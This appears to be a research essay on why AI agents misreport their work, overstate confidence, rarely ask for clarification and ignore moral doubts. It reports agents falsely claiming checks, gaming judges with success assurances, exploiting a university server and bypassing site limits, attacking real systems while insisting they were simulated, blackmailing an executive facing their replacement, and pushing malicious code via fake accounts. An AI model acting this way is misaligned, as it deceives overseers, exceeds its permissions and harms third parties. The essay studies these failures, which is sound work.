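Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, cite two examples of this in training. In Qwen-AgentWorld, a model learning to simulate the output of an agent's tools began to insert assurances of success into that output. This raised its score from the model judging it but did not make the simulation more accurate. In another project, SALMON, an assistant began ending its answers with a statement that they were helpful or even perfect, and its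 developers added a rule against this. In a test with GPT-4 as the judge, however, a fixed persuasive reply with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons, though more elaborate tricks did much better.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025) that an early version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, often claimed to have run code. It had no tool for running code in the conversations studied. When asked for a large prime number, it gave a number and said it had tested it. The number was divisible by 3, and the model then said it had made a copying error. OpenAI's reasoning models made such false claims more often than its ordinary GPT models did.

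That difference points towards reinforcement learning. Transluce suggested that when training rewards only correct answers, it gives a model no incentive to admit that it can't do something. Transluce also proposed a cause closer to plain prediction. The models could not see their chains of thought from earlier turns, so a model asked how it had found the prime had no record of what it had done and could only produce the kind of account that usually follows such a question.

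Halstead and Westover found similar behaviour in o3-mini, a smaller model. They told it to run a piece of code by hand, exactly as written, and stressed that the answer mattered. Its chain of thought on such requests often showed that it was knowingly claiming work it had not done. They argue that this could result from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules before answering, and propose experiments to test other explanations.

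If learning to predict human text is the main cause, models should invent checks straight after pretraining, mostly in the kinds of document where people report checks. If reinforcement learning is the main cause, false claims should become more common during that training and concentrate on things the grader cannot see. The comparison between o3 and the GPT models fits the reinforcement learning explanation better, though the models differed in other ways too. Most likely both contribute, with models learning to write these claims from human text and reinforcement learning then determining how often they do so.

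### How often agents' reports are wrong

The best recent figures come from Yang and colleagues, who took a random sample of real work sessions between developers and coding agents and compared 435 of the agents' reports with records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57.

Few of these may be inventions like o3's. The researchers classified 339 claims that users had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Only 13 (3.8%) misstated whether or when an action had happened, or what it had changed. Another 21 (6.2%) misreported the result of a check. The largest group (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved, often after the agent had made real edits and tests had passed.

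One agent rebuilt a plug-in that kept hanging, then tested its start-up using a stand-in for the program it was supposed to work with. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plug-in would start without hanging. The user tried it immediately, and it hung. Another agent reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from the previous version. A third filtered a code checker's output down to the line showing that it had checked 236 files, and on that basis announced "All clean." A later check found a formatting error.

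These agents did test something, but they didn't connect the test to the claim, and readers of finished documents rarely see that connection either. The 3.8% probably understates invention, though, because users who challenge a report have usually seen something break, while users whose code works have little reason to ask whether the agent really ran the tests. The 37% avoids this bias because it comes from a random sample, but it covers every kind of unfaithful claim, not just invention.

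Correcting a false report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes.

An unfaithful report isn't necessarily deceptive. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, distinguishes the two by the evidence the agent had. If an agent correctly reports that the visible tests passed and hidden tests later fail, that is an ordinary error. For a report to count as deceptive, the record must show that the agent was aware of a failure, unfinished work or a check it hadn't done, and that its final report contradicted this. Collecting this evidence takes effort. *Knowing When to Stop* covers thousands of runs by eight models, but most of the models' claims of successful verification remain unaudited, so the paper can't give an overall rate of false claims.

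#### Whether the problem is shrinking

Developers report large improvements on their own tests. OpenAI selected coding tasks likely to elicit dishonesty and counted misleading final answers, including false reports of completed actions and verification. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol gave misleading answers four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When tasks needed a search tool that was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra to leave this out. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's June system card, reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6.

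Tests chosen to provoke dishonesty can't show how common it is in ordinary use. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and an automated monitor flagged less serious misbehaviour in 13.6% of them for GPT-6 Astra and 19.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Typical examples include overstated confidence and overclaimed success. In a separate test by Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo cautioned that Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested, which makes the low rate less reassuring.

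Progress has also been uneven. According to Anthropic's September system card, Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to lie. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and found that problems of all kinds became rarer per user message between February 2025 and April 2026, while inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of those that remained. This suggests that agents' work improved faster than their accounts of it, though it doesn't mean that false reports became more common.

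Such large changes between neighbouring models don't quite prove that post-training is the cause. OpenAI says its improvements ranged from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, and it does not separate their effects.

### Evidence that the surroundings were real

Testing is also useless if an agent explains the result away. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open, so their initial false belief was not their fault. The assessment examines three of the incidents in depth and focuses mostly on how the models handled evidence that they were online.

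Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and shared the fictional target's name. The model almost never questioned or tested this assumption. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the record with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often, so testing the assumption would probably have mattered.

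An internal research model did run tests. It spent a long time investigating whether the internet it could reach was real. Most of what it found indicated that it was, but the model concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It eventually realised its mistake and stopped at once, but in most re-runs it carried on.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which took harmful actions while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence, one piece at a time and without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. In re-runs with clearer evidence, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Several times, faced with signs that the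 internet was real, it reasoned that its next step would work either way, which would make testing pointless because no result would change the plan.

Anthropic at first accepted the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that account and said it should not have made strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model said. An automated monitor also took Mythos 5's reasoning at face value, accepted that the environment was simulated, and would have missed the incident.

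The cause is unclear. Anthropic calls the pattern biased reasoning and found examples of it in records from reinforcement learning, but it did not become more common as that training went on. This counts against the simplest version of the theory that the training rewarded it. The findings also don't show that finished plans in pretraining text are the cause, because Anthropic did not test changing that text. Adding more training environments aimed at alignment reduced the behaviour.

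Anthropic considers such conduct unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out an attack. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

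## Hesitating and consulting others

The engineer phoned a colleague after feeling unsure about the nightly backup. For the call to save the data, the engineer had to notice the doubt, stop writing, and reach someone who knew more. If each of these happens 80% of the time, all three happen only 51% of the time (0.8³), so the check would often fail even in people. A model can fail at the same points. It may have no signal of uncertainty, write confidently despite one, or mention a doubt and carry on without asking anybody.

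### How much advice helps people

Psychologists usually study advice by asking people for estimates. For example, a participant guesses the year of a historical event, sees another person's guess, and gives a final answer. In Ilan Yaniv's *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2004), advice made people significantly more accurate, though it could have helped them more. They gave their own opinion more weight than the adviser's, and they discounted advice more when it was far from their own view. More knowledgeable people also discounted advice more.

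Suppose two people are equally accurate, with independent errors and an average squared error of 1. If one of them gives the other's guess a weight of w, the squared error of the result is

(1 − w)² + w²

Averaging the guesses (w = 0.5) cuts the error to 0.5. People in these experiments typically move only about 30% of the way towards the advice. If they did so every time, the error would be 0.58, so consistent underweighting adds little to it. But Jack Soll and Richard Larrick found in *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (2009) that people often pick one guess, more often their own, instead of blending the two. Someone who averages in 60% of cases and ignores the advice in the other 40% also has an average weight of 0.3, but an error of 0.70.

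The engineer's colleague, by contrast, knew something the engineer didn't, that nobody had restored the backup since the spring. Averaging the guesses of ten people who had never looked at the backup would not have revealed this. So the experiments show that people underuse advice, but they are a poor guide to how much damage such a phone call prevents.

Consultation helps much less when the adviser makes the same mistakes. If two equally accurate people's errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their guesses leaves (1 + ρ)/2 of one person's squared error, or 90% when ρ is 0.8. Consultation can also make errors more alike. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 people factual questions over five rounds. The people who saw others' answers converged and became more confident, but the group got no closer to the truth.

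Groups can also agree before the important fact comes up. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus gave the members of each group different parts of the information about candidates in a mock election. Together, the members had enough to identify the best candidate. But they mostly discussed what everyone already knew, and chose the candidate most of them had preferred at the start. In the same way, a migration meeting could approve the plan without hearing from the one person who knows about the backup.

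### Whether a model knows that it is unsure

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. It also needs to discriminate, which means giving higher chances to the things that do happen. A forecaster that gives every migration the average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help in deciding which migration needs a phone call.

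Pretraining encourages a form of calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a model were systematically overconfident, rescaling its probabilities would lower the pretraining loss, so training should remove the error. The paper reprints an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, and notes that models can lose this calibration in post-training.

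However, this is calibration about text, such as how often engineers write "delete the old copy", and not about whether a particular backup works.

#### Agents' forecasts of their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had one agent attempt each of 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success, either during the work or by reviewing the finished code. The second agent could read files but not run anything.

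| Model | Actual success | Forecast a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | After the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

During the work, the forecasts fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, so the drop was a poor sign of failure, even though it looks like growing doubt. Claude's forecasts fell slightly more in the successful runs (46 points, against 38). Most of the confidence returned once the code was finished.

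In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before work began, the forecasting agent gave a 45% chance of success and said the biggest risk was getting the exact name of an option in Chromium, the browser's underlying software, without a reference to check, a doubt specific enough that an engineer would know what to ask. After seeing plausible code, the reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82%, but the code failed. Across all three models, forecasts made beforehand distinguished successes from failures slightly better than reviews did, although with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

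Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its estimates equally for code that worked and code that failed, so it sounded more careful but was no better at spotting failures. The other two models seemed to lower their estimates more for the code that failed.

Consulting a different model may not help much either, because models' errors can be correlated. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before starting work on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the models had to look for bugs, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

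These models date from late 2025, and newer ones succeed more often, which would shrink the gap between forecast and success even if the forecasts got no better at picking out failures. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that stated confidence exceeded actual success under all three prompting methods it tested. It suggests that agents tend to justify an action they have committed to instead of criticising it. The confidence scores were still useful for ranking cases by how doubtful they were, which may be enough for deciding when to ask.

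#### Training an agent to forecast

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state, at every step of a task, its confidence that the attempt would eventually succeed. If it states confidence c, and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, it earns

1 − (c − Y)²

If an agent's true chance of success is p and it states a confidence of c, its expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c equals p. An agent with a 30% chance of success receives an average reward of 0.79 if it states 30%, and 0.43 if it states 90%. Overconfidence lowers the expected reward, which it doesn't do when training rewards only success.

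In a simulated household, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 42 points to below 12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. So overconfidence is not fixed in models that learned from human text, though this result comes from one small model in a simple environment.

The trained agent could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it had much more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a migration, this is like knowing that old databases tend to cause trouble without noticing that the current one is causing it.

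### Whether it says so

A model can carry some information about its uncertainty and still write as if it were certain. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Such disagreement is a usable sign of doubt, but someone who asked once would have seen only a confident date.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues examined this gap in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024). The models of the time rarely expressed uncertainty, even when they were wrong. When prompted to state how sure they were, they gave confident answers that were wrong 47% of the time on average. The researchers also examined the human preference data that developers use in post-training and found that raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty.

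That bias can pass into training through the reward model, a program that learns from the raters' choices and scores answers during reinforcement learning. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that reward models favoured answers with high stated confidence, whatever their quality. If a model gets a lower score for writing "I haven't confirmed that the backup works", it will learn to leave the sentence out. The same scoring could also lead agents to report checks they never ran.

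Raters may have good reason to dislike hedging. A reader with a simple question has little use for five qualifications, and a model that hedges everything is as hard to use as one that never hedges. But safety depends on the model expressing doubt in the right places, and a general preference for confidence removes useful doubts along with useless ones.

### Whether it stops and asks

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested this on 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions or writing a sales report. They made versions of each task with instructions that were unclear or incomplete about the goal, the context (for example, which data source to trust) or the constraints (what the agent may open or change). They also varied the harness, which is the software that connects a model to its tools and manages the information it receives. Five models attempted every version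 three times under each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs, including those with full instructions.

| What the instructions left out | Agent asked for clarification | Agent finished the task | Agent kept to the constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Context | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| Constraints | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% |

Agents given full instructions finished 77.0% of the tasks and kept to the constraints in 98.7%. An agent with no goal soon gets stuck, but it still asked in fewer than a third of runs. An agent that doesn't know the constraints can finish the job without being stopped by the missing information, and it almost never asked. The engineer's doubt was of this second kind, because nothing about the backup stopped anyone from writing a complete and convincing plan.

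Nobody had told the agents about the constraints they broke, so the 4.7% doesn't measure disobedience. But a careful newcomer would ask before opening some of the material. Huang and colleagues looked closely at one pairing of model and harness. With full instructions, one run in 141 exposed secrets or internal information, compared with 134 when the instructions didn't mention the restrictions.

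The agents that asked questions never got a reply, so Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have achieved. For each run in which an agent asked, they replaced the result with that agent's average result under full instructions. The estimated success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. The second gain was small because agents asked about constraints in too few runs, although answers would have fixed most of those runs.

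How often agents asked depended heavily on the harness. With the same five models, agents asked in 26.6% of runs under a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% under the other three, averaged over all the incomplete and ambiguous versions.

The wording of the instructions also affects whether an agent asks. *LHAW* (2026), another benchmark that removes information from long tasks, adds a warning to the agent's instructions that critical details may be missing, along with a tool for asking the user. The agent still has to decide whether to ask, but unlike the engineer, it doesn't have to suspect on its own that something is missing. Agents probably ask less in ordinary work, where nobody warns them.

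An agent that suspects information is missing still has to work out what to ask. In *QuestBench* (2025), Li, Kim and Wang gave models problems that each lacked exactly one necessary fact and had them choose which question to ask from a list. The best models of the time did well on school maths but chose correctly only 40% to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems. Being able to solve the complete version of a problem was not enough to identify the right question. Current models would probably do better, but the real task is also harder, because engineers have to come up with the question themselves instead of picking it from a list.

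#### What happens in ordinary use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and the difference grew as tasks became more complex. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%.

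That looks much better than the benchmark results, but the reasons for stopping make the comparison less favorable. The most common one (35%) was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Clarifying a vague or incomplete request accounted for 13%, asking for missing credentials or access for 12%, and seeking approval before an action for 11%. When users interrupted, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Claude Code could presumably have asked for some of that information.

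Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, some of its questions may be unnecessary, and product features may affect the figures. Claude also did the classifying. The count can't include questions the agent should have asked but didn't, so it doesn't show how often Claude Code would have missed the broken backup.

#### When asking costs too much

An agent that asked about everything would be safe and nearly useless. A question is worth asking if

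p × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer would prevent a mistake, L is the cost of the mistake, and c is the cost of asking. With a 5% chance of a broken backup and 1,000 hours of work to reconstruct the records, a ten-minute call saves 50 hours on average. If instead there is a 20% chance that the user would prefer a different file name, and renaming the file takes two minutes, the question saves 24 seconds and isn't worth an interruption. The engineer is less doubtful about the backup than about the file name but should ask only about the backup. Good calibration is therefore not enough, because the agent also has to judge what a mistake would cost.

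An AI that asks its users too many questions can also get worse answers from them. Claude Code asks permission for each action by default, but experienced users increasingly turn this off. They approved everything automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

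Cursor, whose coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, has published figures for a mode in which a second program reviews risky actions. Some corporate customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked, while about 7% of chats in the new mode were interrupted at least once. These figures aren't directly comparable because the first counts actions and the second counts whole chats. In most blocked cases, the agent received an explanation from the reviewing program and found a safer way to continue without involving a person. This saves the user's time, but the reviewing program has no access to information about the backup either.

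### Working around an obstacle

In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company describes most of this behaviour as persistence, meaning that when Claude can't finish a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping.

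Claude Mythos Preview, for example, got an error from a university's public analysis tool. It examined a script on the university's server, found a flaw that let it run its own commands there, and used the flaw to complete the calculation. In a different test, an unreleased research model lost access to the practice copy of a government form, either because the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and submitted the real form instead. Several models used link shorteners to get around a limit on the length of web addresses, which Anthropic had imposed partly for security.

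Each of these obstacles was an obvious place to stop. An engineer whose practice form wouldn't load would probably tell somebody. The models treated the failure as part of the problem, much as the PocketOS agent did when its credential didn't match.

In one exception, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. It had the right rule but misjudged where it was in the process. A person can make the same mistake, and asking "is this the last step?" would have prevented it.

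Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The company was looking for unintended actions, so its report can't show how often models met an obstacle and stopped. *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) reports the company's warning that nobody can reliably establish a model's motives from its own explanations. "Persistence" therefore describes only what the models did.

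Sometimes an agent has nobody to ask. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes a security exercise in January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target, which made the task impossible. The model tried eight times to exit, but the exercise gave it no way out. It kept looking for a solution until it attacked a real organisation's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise. It considered in only 1% of its reasoning blocks that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party.

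Anthropic defines recklessness as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, and the attack fits that description. But the model first tried to stop, as a cautious person would, and its attempts had no effect. Partly for that reason, Anthropic was less worried about this incident than about the others. Many tests and training tasks run without a person present, so a model may gain nothing by stopping in them.

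### Why agents carry on

Under the argument about finished plans, models would guess confidently because their training text is confident. Kalai and colleagues' theory makes part of that explanation precise. They prove that even if the training text contained no errors, a calibrated model would still make up some facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear there only once, a pretrained model should give false answers for at least about 20% of birthdays. A model can't have learned the state of one company's backup from the training text, because it doesn't appear there at all.

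In the same theory, though, "I don't know" is a valid answer, and a pretrained model gives it about as often as it appears in the training text. Training on forum threads could therefore teach a model to ask, at least when the task looks more like a thread than a finished plan.

Kalai and colleagues mostly blame tests that reward guessing for what happens after pretraining. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" or a request for clarification earns nothing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used this kind of scoring, and the tenth gave only partial credit for admitting ignorance.

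Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), so it should say it doesn't know. This would change behaviour only to the extent that developers train models to do well on such tests. That seems likely, though Kalai and colleagues argue for it but don't measure it.

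The most direct evidence concerns training to finish tasks. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is removing or fixing training environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions, so some environments did reward the behaviour that the October report describes. Anthropic has not published a comparison of models trained with and without these environments, which would show how much they contributed to that behaviour.

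Training to finish tasks would also explain the pattern in *AM-Bench*. An agent can't finish without knowing the goal, so it loses little by asking, but it can still score well without knowing a constraint. Forum text might produce the same pattern, since people who answer questions often ask what the poster is trying to do and probably ask less often whether the poster has permission. Huang and colleagues tested only finished commercial and open models, so their results can't separate these two explanations. However, the same models, with the same pretraining, asked questions roughly two and a half to three times as often under NullClaw as under the other harnesses, which counts against an explanation based on source text alone.

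Developers can evidently change how often a model asks questions. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks, and Hathidara's agent learned to lower its confidence within 120 rounds of training. It may be harder to teach a model which ordinary-looking details to doubt.

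## Moral second thoughts

Testing and consulting help a planner find out whether a plan will achieve its aim, while moral second thoughts can lead the planner to drop a plan even if it would. A dry run or a phone call would not have stopped the engineer from deleting the idle customer accounts, because the deletion would have worked.

This also makes the step easy to lose without anyone noticing. A plan with a technical fault eventually fails, and somebody investigates. But the deletion would have cut storage costs as promised, and the company might have heard from a few annoyed customers.

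### The air strike that Kennedy did not order

Governments seldom record their moral doubts, but unusually good records survive from October 1962. On October 16, President John F. Kennedy learned that American spy planes had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He secretly taped many of the meetings that followed, and officials took minutes at others.

On the first day's tape, President Kennedy says the United States will certainly take out the missiles. The main open question was how much else to bomb. In *50 Years After Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison writes that Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, had no doubt that the president would have ordered an air strike and then an invasion if he had been forced to choose within 48 hours.

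The moral objection is clear on the tape of October 18. George Ball, the under secretary of state, said that attacking without warning would be like Pearl Harbor, and that people might expect that of the Soviet Union but not of the United States. Robert Kennedy supported him and asked what kind of country America would be afterwards. According to the minutes of the next day's meeting, Kennedy said that thousands of Cubans would die without warning. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who favoured a strike, thought the comparison with Pearl Harbor was false.

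By October 20, the president preferred a naval blockade, but he had not given up the strike. Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962) records a discussion the following morning about how soon troops could land after an air attack (within seven days). General Maxwell Taylor could promise to destroy only about 90% of the known missiles. Robert Kennedy argued against attacking first because it would be another Pearl Harbor and could provoke a Soviet response that led to nuclear war.

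#### The speech he gave and the one he didn't

Someone had already drafted a speech announcing the strike. RFE/RL (2012) printed its opening, in which the president says that "with a heavy heart, and in necessary fulfillment of my oath of office" he has ordered an attack, and that the air force has now carried it out. Axios (2022) describes a blank space in the draft for the first reports of the fighting.

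Sources disagree about who wrote the draft. Axios reports that Jeff Nussbaum, a speechwriter for President Biden, attributes it to Kennedy's speechwriter Ted Sorensen, a committed pacifist. Military History Now (2017) attributes it to the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and says that Sorensen supposedly could not bring himself to write it. If that is right, Sorensen refused on moral grounds, and his objection produced no text.

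In the address he actually gave, on October 22, Kennedy reported the missile sites and announced the blockade, which he called a quarantine. He used plenty of moral language, nearly all of it about Soviet deception and the defence of freedom. He didn't mention the proposed surprise attack, the comparison with Pearl Harbor, or anyone's change of mind. He came closest when he said the chosen path was "full of hazards, as all paths are". Someone who read only the address would see a government sure of its own morality, and couldn't tell that officials had spent days arguing about it.

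#### How much the moral argument mattered

In *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy (1969) recalled that during the early talk of a strike he passed his brother a note saying he now knew how Tojo had felt when planning Pearl Harbor. The memoir made the moral argument against a strike famous. Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library, later compared it with the tapes and concluded that it badly misrepresented its author, who was often among the more hawkish advisers. On the first day's tape, Robert Kennedy wonders aloud about finding a pretext for war, such as sinking a ship. Dominic Tierney, a political scientist, holds that the Pearl Harbor comparison did change minds, including Robert Kennedy's.

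Both can be partly right, since somebody who looked for a pretext on Tuesday could be troubled by a surprise attack on Thursday. It is harder to separate the moral objections from the practical ones, because the same people raised both in the same meetings. Even someone who didn't care about Cuban lives had reason to oppose an air strike that would probably miss some missiles. The tapes can't show whether the president would have ordered a strike that was certain to succeed.

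The change of plan looks very fortunate in hindsight. Decades later, Russian officials disclosed that Soviet forces in Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons, which the Americans did not know about when they discussed invading. But this is one case, and people remember it partly because it ended well.

### Whether second thoughts make people safer

Experiments can separate some of the factors that occurred together in the crisis. In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene gave participants a story about a brother and sister who have consensual sex once, using contraception. Each participant then read either a strong or a weak argument that this was not wrong. The quality of the argument made little difference when people answered immediately, but when they had to think for two minutes first, those who had read the strong argument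 became more accepting.

So time can help a good argument work, as it may have for Ball's. But the experiment made people more permissive. Reflection can remove an objection as well as raise one, and the result doesn't show that the removed objections are always mistaken.

Time may also affect honesty, though the evidence is weak. In 2012, Shaul Shalvi and colleagues had people roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. The results suggested that people lied less when they had plenty of time and no excuse for lying. In one version, participants had an excuse because they rolled again after the roll that counted, and could report a better number they had seen on a later roll. Two attempts to replicate the version without the excuse found no evidence that time made a difference.

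People can also agree about what is right and then not do it. In 1997, Daniel Batson and colleagues asked participants to divide two tasks, one with a chance of a prize and one dull, between themselves and a stranger. Most participants took the better task, although very few of them said afterwards that this was the moral choice. When the experimenters provided a coin, about half of the participants flipped it, and around nine in ten of those still ended up with the better task, when a fair coin would have given it to half of them. These participants had thought about fairness enough to flip the coin, and then found some way around the result.

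A lifetime of moral reflection does not seem to help much either. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed professors in the United States for *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*. About 60% of the ethicists rated eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. However, the ethicists did not clearly behave better than their colleagues on any issue in the survey.

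The claim that much of the safety of human planning comes from second thoughts is weaker for moral objections than for dry runs, because a person who wants to go ahead can often find a reason why an objection doesn't apply. A dry run that stops halfway is harder to explain away.

### What models know about right and wrong

Moral reflection is common in writing, unlike dry runs or abandoned drafts. Novels follow characters through guilt and changes of heart, memoirs describe regret, and advice columns print somebody's plan with a stranger's opinion that it is cruel. A model trained on all this should have learned that deleting people's records without asking might be wrong. But migration plans in the training text seldom include that thought, and advice columns usually cover personal problems, such as disputes with relatives or landlords.

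A model may not use its moral knowledge when it is planning something and nobody has asked about ethics. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, was the first widely discussed evidence of this. It gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then sent the threat.

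Those models had the moral thought unprompted, so missing knowledge can't explain their behavior. However, the researchers had deliberately built a situation with few other ways out, and all the models are now old. It is also unclear how seriously the models took the scenario. When researchers had Claude Opus 4 state whether the scenario was real or a test, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it said "real" and 6.5% of the runs where it said "test".

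Reminders about ethics have some effect. In the same study, adding instructions not to endanger people or use their personal affairs as leverage reduced the harmful behaviour without ending it. In an earlier experiment, *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (2023), Alexander Pan and colleagues had language models play text adventures full of chances to lie, steal and kill. Telling the models to behave morally reduced the harm they did but also lowered their scores somewhat. A second thought would require the model to notice the problem itself, whereas a reminder comes from a developer who has already noticed it.

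### An attack on a real developer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a more realistic case by accident. In July 2026, it gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

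XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run. Mythos 5 tried the permitted methods first. When they failed, it chose a GitHub project that it had not properly linked to the exercise and that belonged to a developer who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code and emailed the developer to urge approval. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, the model called the problem an honest mistake, pretended to fix it, and tried to add the code again. It used fake accounts to press its case and stopped only when the run reached its limit. The developer never accepted the code, and AISI found no real harm.

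Pressure to finish may have contributed. Some exercises mistakenly prohibited the intended solution, and Mythos 5 attempted it in seven of ten such runs.

#### Telling the model that the target was real

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces the institute's study of why this happened. For the full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited a summary that Mythos 5 had written of its work just before it submitted the malicious code. Software has a model write such a summary when a task outgrows the amount of text the model can process at once, and the model continues from it. The researchers inserted up to 16 clarifications saying or implying that the developer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, and that the internet was real. Then they either let the model continue, with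 a simulator standing in for the internet, or asked it about the developer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four clarifications, most of Mythos 5's answers were that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, the clarifications didn't reduce its attacks. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in each of 25 runs.

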